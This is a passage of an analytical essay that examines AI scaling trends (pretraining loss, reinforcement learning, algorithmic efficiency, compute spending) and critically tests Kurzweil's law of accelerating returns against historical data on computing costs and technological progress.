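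The largest models may now be close to this limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write loosely of "hundreds of trillions of tokens". They say that companies train models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla formula recommends for models of that size. This wastes computation during training, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

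Companies supplement human text with synthetic data written by other models. Patel and Han did not test how much this can extend the supply of text. If synthetic data adds little, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall, though they have no particular reason to think so. Reinforcement learning depends less on human text, but someone still has to provide problems whose answers a program can check.

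### The slowdown of 2024 and what followed

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once one of the strongest believers in scale, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was now returning to an "age of research", with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and by then he was running a company founded on that premise.

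Many researchers shared his doubts. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

OpenAI's figures largely confirm the reports. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The scaling law may still hold, because it predicts modest gains. If a company uses ten times as much computation and divides the increase evenly between model size and data, the Chinchilla formula predicts that the two reducible terms of the loss will shrink by only about 30%, which would disappoint a company that expected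 more.

According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss began falling faster in February 2026, at 0.156 per year, seven times the previous rate. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued, but would like to see them plotted against training computation. That comparison matters here because a curve plotted against time looks the same whether OpenAI got better returns on its computation or used more of it.

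In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computation at once. Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

Anthropic's losses fit gw's explanation fairly well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes them as falling sharply in 2026, but the speed-up was much smaller than OpenAI's. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 per year. It then fell about twice as fast, to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Part of this speed-up may come from dating the earlier models by their release, which can't be done for an unreleased one. The two companies measure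 loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Still, if returns to pretraining had improved sevenfold across the industry, the decline in Anthropic's losses should have sped up more.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Capabilities kept rising even while pretraining loss barely changed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table shows some of these figures, as 机器之心 reports them.

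| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, because o3 had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

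So the interpretation of the AAAI survey depends on what respondents meant by "current approaches". If most meant larger pretraining runs, the results of the next two years mostly supported their doubts, since the largest gains came from something else. If they meant language models in general, their doubts are about the core claim, and the slowdown in pretraining is weak evidence either way.

Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, its charts showed accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rising by roughly the same amount each time computation was multiplied by a given factor, both for training and for answering. So a steady rise in accuracy again takes exponentially more computation.

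Reinforcement learning also started from a small base, which allowed unusually fast growth for a while. If a company uses 1% as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, it can increase that amount a hundredfold before the two are equal. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole computation budget. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that this catch-up growth explains the recent acceleration in METR's time horizons. The commenter calculates that if the catch-up ended soon, it would have brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

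Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That pace lasted two years, longer than one would expect from a brief catch-up. But in late 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the faster growth came first from OpenAI, whose progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and then from Anthropic, whose progress did the same in late 2025. If both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, the second prolonged the industry's faster growth without adding a new source of progress.

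All of these comparisons assume that a one-point gain on the index represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has this property. That makes claims of a twofold acceleration and claims of a slowdown equally shaky.

Longer answers raise a different worry, that companies are improving results through spending they cannot keep increasing. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes this. One way to check is to compare growth in the cost of running an agent with growth in its time horizon. If an agent completes tasks twice as long for twice the money, its cost per hour of human work has not risen. The almost 400-fold fall in the cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles also suggests that high running costs need not last.

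Better pretraining may not be necessary for a while. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They are unsure how much future progress depends on better pretraining.

### Better methods

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

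Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models supports the same conclusion. He says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since companies need a great deal of it for experiments and synthetic data as well as for the final training run.

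Patel and Han studied where the gains in pretraining came from. They took a published model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on many combinations of these, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. By 2025, better data had the same effect as 12 times as much computation, and better designs had the same effect as 3.7 times as much. Since the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, their combined effect over the six years was equivalent to about 44 times as much computation.

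That is less than twofold a year, far below Ho and colleagues' sixfold. Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and the companies' secret methods, which must explain part of the difference. Scale probably explains another part. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves only 10% at 10²⁰ operations but is four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Patel and Han likewise think better designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible. If so, a company that stopped increasing its computation would also get less from its new algorithms.

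### How long the inputs can grow

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending growth at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling each year until late 2029, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year, roughly 8% of current US economic output. Spending growth therefore has to slow within a few years unless revenue grows on a similar scale, although each dollar buys more computation as prices fall.

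A rough calculation shows how much a slowdown would matter. Suppose each doubling of effective computation (the physical amount multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) raises capability by the same amount. If physical computation grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective computation grows 24-fold, and better methods account for ln 6 / ln 24, or 56%, of the progress. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60% to 80%.

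On these assumptions, if computation stopped growing but efficiency kept improving, progress would continue at slightly more than half its present speed. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because researchers need computation to find and test new methods. If efficiency also stopped improving, the same budget would only produce another model about as good as the last.

Extending the recent trend to general intelligence therefore means assuming that budgets will keep multiplying, that researchers will keep finding better methods at a similar rate, or some combination of both. A scaling law supports neither assumption, since it describes how performance improves with more computation under a given method. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, with AI itself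 contributing. He may be right, but this is a forecast about research, and it needs support from the history of research and technology.

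## Kurzweil's law and how he derives it

Kurzweil thinks the history of technology provides that support. He named the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His 2001 essay sets the law out point by point and applies it to every evolutionary process, including the evolution of life. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) gives a narrower version, in which information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

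### The mechanism

The law starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use computers to design better ones, which then speed up further design work. Kurzweil sees the same loop in biology, where DNA made faster evolutionary "experiments" possible and the basic animal body plans then let brains evolve quickly.

In Kurzweil's account, this loop keeps running because a new method takes over whenever the S-curve of the old one levels off. He describes a second feedback loop in which people invest more in improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. A quantity whose doubling time shrinks from three years to two and then to one is growing faster than any ordinary exponential, which has a fixed doubling time.

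Critics often object that exponential growth uses up its resources, as rabbits do in a new habitat. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on two resources much harder to exhaust: the tools it has already produced, and the new options that come from human ingenuity and changing markets. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he makes the same point by saying that evolution is not a closed system. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit on computation, but does not expect computation to reach it this century. He explains why there will be new methods to try, but not why one of them must be good enough, or ready when the old method runs out.

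### The equations

The essay has a simple mathematical model, which Kurzweil restated in an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). V is the computing power that a fixed amount of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. The c's are constants. The model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

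V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is

W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t),

where W₀ is the starting stock of knowledge. If c₁c₂ is 0.1 per year, knowledge doubles about every seven years. The essay leaves out W₀ and adds up knowledge from zero, which taken literally means that nothing ever grows, because without knowledge there is no computing power to produce any.

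To include investment, Kurzweil assumes that spending on computation, N, also grows exponentially, and that knowledge grows in proportion to N × V:

N = c₃ exp(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)]

Growth is double exponential when the exponent itself grows exponentially. (W₀ is now a constant, not the knowledge at time zero.) The essay gives a different solution, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), and also calls it a double exponential. But the two exponents multiply, so the logarithm of V grows only as t², not exponentially. The 2005 version corrects this.

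Kurzweil calls the first equation conservative because innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. Two improvements that each double a chip's speed make it four times as fast, whereas adding their gains would make it three times as fast. But the result depends heavily on this equation. If computing power rose with the square of knowledge, knowledge would become infinite in a finite time. If it rose with the square root, knowledge would eventually grow only as the square of time. Kurzweil considers the infinite case in the appendix and rejects it because matter and energy seem to be finite and the data fit a double exponential.

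His formula for the twentieth-century data is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11),

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. It gives 0.00001 for 1900 and about 2.5 billion for 2000.

This formula is hard to reconcile with his explanation. His model makes the growth rate of knowledge proportional to spending. Since the growth rate in the formula rises 3.4-fold in a century, spending should also have risen only 3.4-fold, or about 1.2% a year. Yet Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, describes an industry that grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue. If the growth rate were proportional to spending, even a thousandfold increase in spending would have cut a three-year doubling time to about a day. The mismatch probably arises because extra spending has strongly diminishing returns, which the model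 leaves out.

The later data also look more like ordinary exponential growth. The formula implies a doubling time of about 11 months by 2023. In 2024 Kurzweil put the doubling time at about 16 months, longer than the one year he had reported in 2001. He also described his price-performance chart as roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

The equations also contain no S-curves or changes of method. They assume that knowledge always converts into computing power at the same rate, which is possible only if a new method takes over whenever an old one reaches its limit. The model therefore cannot show that new methods will keep arriving, and the argument that they will has to come from history.

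### The historical evidence

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 bought at constant prices. They used five successive technologies:

| Technology | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | Machines used in the 1890 US census |
| Relays | A British codebreaking machine of the Second World War |
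| Vacuum tubes | The computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election |
| Separate transistors | Computers used in the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | The personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

By Kurzweil's count, performance for the same money doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of the five technologies, so Kurzweil argues that the wider trend would continue after Moore's law ends. He also presents exponential trends in memory, communication speeds, DNA sequencing and the number of computers on the internet.

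The chart shows that computing kept improving through four changes of technology. This is evidence that a successor can arrive in time, but four cases from one industry are a small basis for a law. In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over. The latest machine on the chart he used in 2025 was still an Nvidia chip, so the fifth technology, the integrated circuit, had lasted longer than he expected.

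A second chart shows major events in the history of life and technology, from the first living things to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic scales. The intervals shrink from two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to 14 years between the personal computer and the Web. The points lie close to a straight line. To show that the pattern did not depend on his own choice of events, Kurzweil combined 15 lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan, although critics still dispute how such lists select events. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events into 28 clusters and found a similar pattern.

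Even if the events are well chosen, the line does not show exponential growth, which would have a constant doubling time. The line's slope is about one, so the gap before the next event is roughly a fixed share of the time remaining until the present. The rate of events therefore took about 500,000 years to double starting from a million years ago, but only about 5,000 years starting from 10,000 years ago. The chart looks more like the kind of growth Kurzweil rejects in his appendix, where the rate becomes infinite at a particular date, in this case the present.

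### 20,000 years of progress in one century

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, doubles every decade. He doesn't show the calculation, but his numbers come out almost exactly if each decade counts at the rate it reaches at its end. The first decade then contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 10 × 4 = 40, and the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. The total is

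10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This method overstates the total, because the rate reaches its final value only at the end of each decade. Letting the rate rise continuously gives lower figures:

| Period | Progress, counting each decade at its final rate | Progress, counting continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 2000 | 20 years | 14 years |
| 2000 to 2025 | 100 years | 67 years |
| 2000 to 2100 | 20,460 years | about 14,800 years |

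The first method also reproduces Kurzweil's claims that the twentieth century achieved about 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate and that the next 100 years' worth at that rate would take only 25 years. Under both methods, the twenty-first century is about a thousand times as productive as the twentieth, so the choice of method hardly affects his comparison.

The assumption that progress doubles every decade matters much more. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* points out that this means growth of about 7% a year. If the same rate held in the past, people made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as from 1,000,000 BC to 1992, which the article considers absurd.

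Even if the doubling time used to be much longer, as Kurzweil's chart of events implies, a similar problem arises within the twentieth century, where he does rely on doubling every decade. The 1990s would then have brought as much progress as the previous nine decades combined, which included powered flight, antibiotics and the transistor. This is hard to believe about technology in general, though it might be true of the number of calculations a dollar buys. Kurzweil gives no unit of progress that would settle the matter.

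### How he reaches 2029

Kurzweil's forecasts for AI begin with an estimate of how much computing the brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and 10¹⁹ for one that also reproduces the details of every neuron and connection.

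Kurzweil's formula predicts that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023 and 10¹⁹ around 2031. If this exponential trend holds, underestimating the brain's computing capacity a thousandfold would make his predicted date less than a decade too early. This is a good answer to critics who object only that his estimate of that capacity is rough.

The hardware has fallen behind Kurzweil's schedule, though. In an interview in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he said the latest Nvidia chip performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. That is 5 × 10¹⁴ per second for $1,000, a twentieth of what he had predicted for 2023, but the two figures may count calculations slightly differently. At a doubling time of 16 months, closing a twentyfold gap takes about six years.

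Kurzweil accepts that hardware is not enough. In 2005 he expected researchers to get the software by studying the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and he thought working models of brain regions would soon follow. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and machines that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. In that test, judges hold text conversations with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which.

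AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs this argument and notes that although Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, he never works out how much understanding is necessary or how many years it will take. Even if that understanding doubled every year, it could still be far too small in 2029.

Language models learned from text rather than brain scans. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted something similar, that computers would learn to read in the 2010s and could then read all the world's literature, but he considered copying the brain the most compelling route. If machines reach human level by 2029, he will have been right about the date despite favouring a different method. That would fit his view that the trend matters more than any one method. This view also makes the law harder to test, since almost any successful method would count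 in its favour.

### How he reaches 2045

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his account, growth rates remain finite, but people without enhanced brains can no longer keep up. He estimates its date by comparing the computing power that the world produces each year with that of all human brains, which he puts at 10²⁶ calculations per second (10 billion brains at 10¹⁶ each).

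| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computation | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Computing power produced in a year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | About equal | A billion times as much |

Kurzweil puts the Singularity in 2045 rather than the early 2030s because he thinks the expansion of intelligence in the early 2030s will not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts asks why machines equal to all of humanity would not already be disruptive, and why the threshold should be a billion times human capacity. Kurzweil gives no clear reason for this threshold, although it moves the date by more than a decade. The fitted formula also gives somewhat different dates, since it has $1,000 buying 10¹⁷ calculations per second in 2026 and 10²⁶ in 2049. So 2045 is best read as a rough date for when an enormous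 amount of computing power will be available, and what that power would do depends on the software.

### What he said in 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil has kept both dates. In the 2025 interview he said he had no reason to change the 2029 forecast, which he first made in 1999. He expects people to disagree for about five years over whether machines have passed the Turing test, and to generally agree by 2029 that they have. He also has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass a stricter version of the test by then.

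Kurzweil told TWiT that a system with general intelligence would match the experts in every field at once. This is a much higher standard than the one in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is a well-educated adult. A machine could therefore pass the Turing test and still fall short of Kurzweil's definition. He points out that it would have to hide some of its abilities during the test, because instant answers to hard mathematics problems would reveal that it is a machine.

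Kurzweil explains language models as a product of cheaper computation. By his figures, a dollar bought 75 quadrillion times as much computing in 2025 as in 1939, and better software added further gains of up to a millionfold on some tasks. He says language models could not have appeared without this growth. That is surely right, but it does not show that they can reach general intelligence. LeCun could accept all of Kurzweil's figures and still expect language models to fall short. Kurzweil's forecast does not depend on language models alone, since he expects them to reach human level in combination with other methods.

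In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that Kurzweil still stood by his 2029 prediction and expected people to merge with AI within two decades, making them up to a million times more intelligent. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he said that putting language and purpose into a machine has "already been done", and described this as people expanding their own thinking. The merger would require a connection between the brain and computers in the cloud, which he expects in the 2030s. Cheaper computation would help, but the connection would also have to be safe and precise enough to extend a person's thinking, and computing prices cannot show when that will happen.

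## Whether the historical record shows acceleration

Kurzweil's equations assume that progress speeds up further progress, so evidence of acceleration has to come from history. He relies mainly on two charts, one of major events since the origin of life and one of how much computation a dollar buys. Critics accept that computers improved enormously, but dispute whether the first chart measures anything, how steady the trend in the second was, and whether other technologies follow the same pattern.

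### The chart of major events

Suppose a historian lists events that happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The first came 500 years before the next one, the second 250 years before, and the third 125 years before. Each gap is half the age of the event that begins it, so

log(gap) = log(age) − log 2,

which is a straight line with a slope of one when both axes are logarithmic. Kurzweil's chart has this shape. Any list that thins out with age in roughly this way will produce it, whatever the reason for the thinning. Important events may really have become more frequent. But historians may also remember recent events in more detail, so that a whole century of the Middle Ages gets one entry and the twentieth century gets ten. The chart does rule out an evenly spaced list, since one event every 100 years would give a horizontal line. It cannot distinguish acceleration from fading memory.

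Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, added that such a line always reaches its singularity at the moment when someone draws it, because an age of zero always means now. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have pointed to 1800. Milestone dates compiled by Theodore Modis, the physicist whose lists Kurzweil used, make it possible to check this:

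| Milestone | Years until the next one | Share of its age in 1800 | Share of its age in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and writing | 2,470 | 52% | 50% |
| Greek democracy | 997 | 45% | 41% |
| Zero and decimals | 901 | 73% | 63% |
| Renaissance | 316 | 93% | 59% |

If the line were perfectly straight with a slope of one, the share would be constant. Seen from 1800, the share rises towards the end, so the line bends a little and Kelly's claim is slightly too strong. But moving the present back two centuries hardly affects the part of the chart older than ancient Greece, which is most of it, since the chart begins billions of years ago. Somebody in 1800 would also have listed more events from the eighteenth century than we do.

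Kevin Drum noticed that the line on Kurzweil's chart of events stopped about 30 years short of the present, and he extended it. The extended line implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart, he reported in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a line on two logarithmic axes. He told Kevin Kelly the same in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), adding that a trend can be extended if it is exponential on an ordinary time axis and there is evidence that the methods behind it will not run out. He wrote that the chart of events shows only that there has been acceleration in the past.

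Kurzweil is right about the mathematics, but his answer means that the chart supports no forecast. The chart is also weak evidence about the past, because people remember recent events better than distant ones, which could produce the same line. Measurements of the same quantity over time, such as the price of computation, are much better evidence.

### Modis's S-curves

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) criticizes the data Kurzweil used. By his account, Kurzweil took 14 lists of milestones from Modis's articles. One had no dates until Modis supplied them, another consisted of Modis's guesses, and a third came from a biology professor's class assignment. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, the average of 13 of the others, and presented all 15 as independent sources.

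Modis also thinks Kurzweil fits the wrong curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows the logistic equation,

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M),

where X is the amount of growth so far, M is its ceiling and α sets the speed. While X is small, the last factor is close to one and growth is almost exponential. When X reaches 13% of the ceiling, the exponential is still only 15% above the logistic curve, so early data can barely tell them apart. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but expects new ones to keep taking over. Modis replies that a series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. If he is right, each successor eventually adds less than the one before and levels off sooner.

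Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to his 28 milestones and compared their forecasts to find out which describes history. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days in 2022. The logistic curve predicted one in 2033 and another in 2078. The exponential forecast has clearly failed, but the logistic one has not done well either. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years ahead of his earlier forecast. He expects the next around 2050 and thinks the rate of change is at or near its peak.

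Modis's new fit uses 13 data points, and its peak comes after all of them, so the decline is entirely extrapolated. The apparent pace also depends on how he dates AI. He puts the previous milestone, the internet, in 1995 and AI 28 years later. If he had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the gap would have been 17 years and the pace would seem to be quickening sharply.

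His forecasts of where growth would level off have also been poor. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise at most about eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion transistors, about 30 times as many as Intel's Poulson, the newest chip in his analysis. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a time at 33% of the population. By 2024 about two thirds of all people were online, according to the International Telecommunication Union. An S-curve fitted to the early part of exponential growth gives little idea of the level at which that growth must eventually end.

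Modis tried to get around this by using Kurzweil's remark that we are near the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes explosive. He found that in past cases, growth after the knee was less than a hundredfold. But he also points out that an exponential has no knee, since it looks the same everywhere and only the scale of the graph makes one part seem steep. Kurzweil's reply to Kelly suggests that the knee is better understood as the point where growth begins to have large consequences. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared, whereas the growth from 10 million to 20 million changed society. We can't use the position of a knee in this sense to predict how much growth remains.

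### Did chips follow a steady exponential?

Moore's law is the most famous part of the computing record. Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that it had never been valid. Part of the problem is that its meaning kept changing. In 1965, Gordon Moore wrote that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component doubled every year. In 1975, he switched to the most complex chips and a doubling time of two years. The popular figure of 18 months was not his, and people later applied it to processing speed and the price of computing as well.

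Tuomi fitted trends to the transistor counts of Intel's processors:

| Period or processor family | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| First decade, from 1971 | 22 months |
| After the introduction of the 80386 | 33 months |
| Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II | 54 months |

Transistor counts then rose quickly again, largely because Intel moved memory, which packs transistors more densely, onto the same chip as the processor. If counts had doubled every 18 months, the 2,250 transistors of 1971 would have become almost 1.5 billion by 2000, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million.

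Kurzweil responded in 2003 that growth with a different doubling time is still exponential, and that his own argument concerns the price and performance of computation, not transistor counts. Tuomi's endpoints support the first point. Growth from 2,250 to 42 million transistors in 29 years averages one doubling every 24.5 months, close to Moore's revised figure of two years, although growth was irregular in between. But the law of accelerating returns predicts that doubling times will shrink, and the doubling time for components on a chip lengthened from one year to two.

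Price and performance are harder to measure, because a new computer is a different product from an old one. Economists estimate what each feature is worth and adjust prices for it. For example, if a faster processor adds $500 to the price this year, and next year the faster computer costs what the slower one does now, the improvement counts as a $500 price cut. One set of estimates that Tuomi reports has the adjusted price of desktop computers falling by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994, and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. That is the acceleration Kurzweil describes, but another economist, using a different method, put the decline between 1995 and 2000 at only 17% a year. Prices halve in 16 months at 41% a year and in almost four years at 17%.

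### What a dollar buys now

Transistors have stopped getting much cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports an analysis by Google's Milind Shah, who found that the cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation, which entered mass production in 2012. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, agrees that costs had flattened and finds that they are now rising in the newest generations. That finding depends on what manufacturers charge for a wafer, the silicon disc they cut into chips. PhoneArena cites a report of a price rise of about 10% to 20% for 2-nanometre wafers, instead of 50%, in which case the cost per transistor would not go up.

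Computation has kept getting cheaper anyway, because designers can arrange the same transistors to do more useful work. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips, weighted by how much customers spent on each chip, rose by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The table compares this with Epoch AI's earlier estimates for graphics chips and with Kurzweil's figures.

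| Measure of computation per dollar | Doubling time | Growth over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula, value for 2023 | 11 months | 1,900-fold |
| Kurzweil's estimate in 2024 | 16 months | 180-fold |
| AI chips sold, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years | 54-fold |
| Graphics chips used in machine learning, earlier data | 2.1 years | 28-fold |
| Best graphics chips, earlier data | 3 years | 10-fold |

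These measures differ. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, measures speed on 32-bit numbers, while AI training typically uses shorter numbers that a chip can process faster. It also counts only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling. Still, none of the measured trends comes close to the formula.

Total computation is growing much faster, partly because companies are buying more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If performance per dollar accounts for a factor of 1.49, spending grows about 1.7-fold a year and contributes more than half of the increase.

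The price of a given AI ability has fallen even faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the price of language-model output at a fixed level of performance falls 10- to 1,000-fold a year. Another study it cites found that the cost of solving one set of mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year, while the cost for another set fell only 3.2-fold. Hardware improves far more slowly than this, so most of the drop must come from better models and software, and from lower profit margins.

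This partly supports Kurzweil. When one source of cheaper computation ran out, others replaced it, as he expected. But the replacements were better designs for silicon chips, not the carbon nanotubes or other new hardware he had in mind, and they have not kept hardware on his schedule.

### Technologies other than computers

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested whether other technologies improve at a steady rate. They used cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and electronics. The researchers repeatedly picked an earlier year, fitted several rules to the data available by then, and checked how well each rule predicted later costs. The rules included a generalized Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which costs fall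 by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles.

Wright's law predicted costs best, but only by a small margin, because production usually grew exponentially as well. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every three years, costs fall by about 7% a year, which is the kind of steady decline Moore's law predicts. If demand stops growing, Moore's law predicts that costs will keep falling at the same rate, while Wright's law predicts that the decline will slow. So if production experience drives improvement, the passage of time alone does not guarantee lower costs.

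Farmer and François Lafond examined the size of forecasting errors in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The declines ranged from a few per cent a year for many chemicals to about 40% a year for transistors. A cost that falls 3% a year takes 23 years to halve, while one that falls 40% a year takes 16 months.

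Farmer and Lafond treat each technology's cost as a steady trend plus random shocks, whose effects persist. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error of a forecast, measured in natural logarithms, is

K √(τ + τ²/m),

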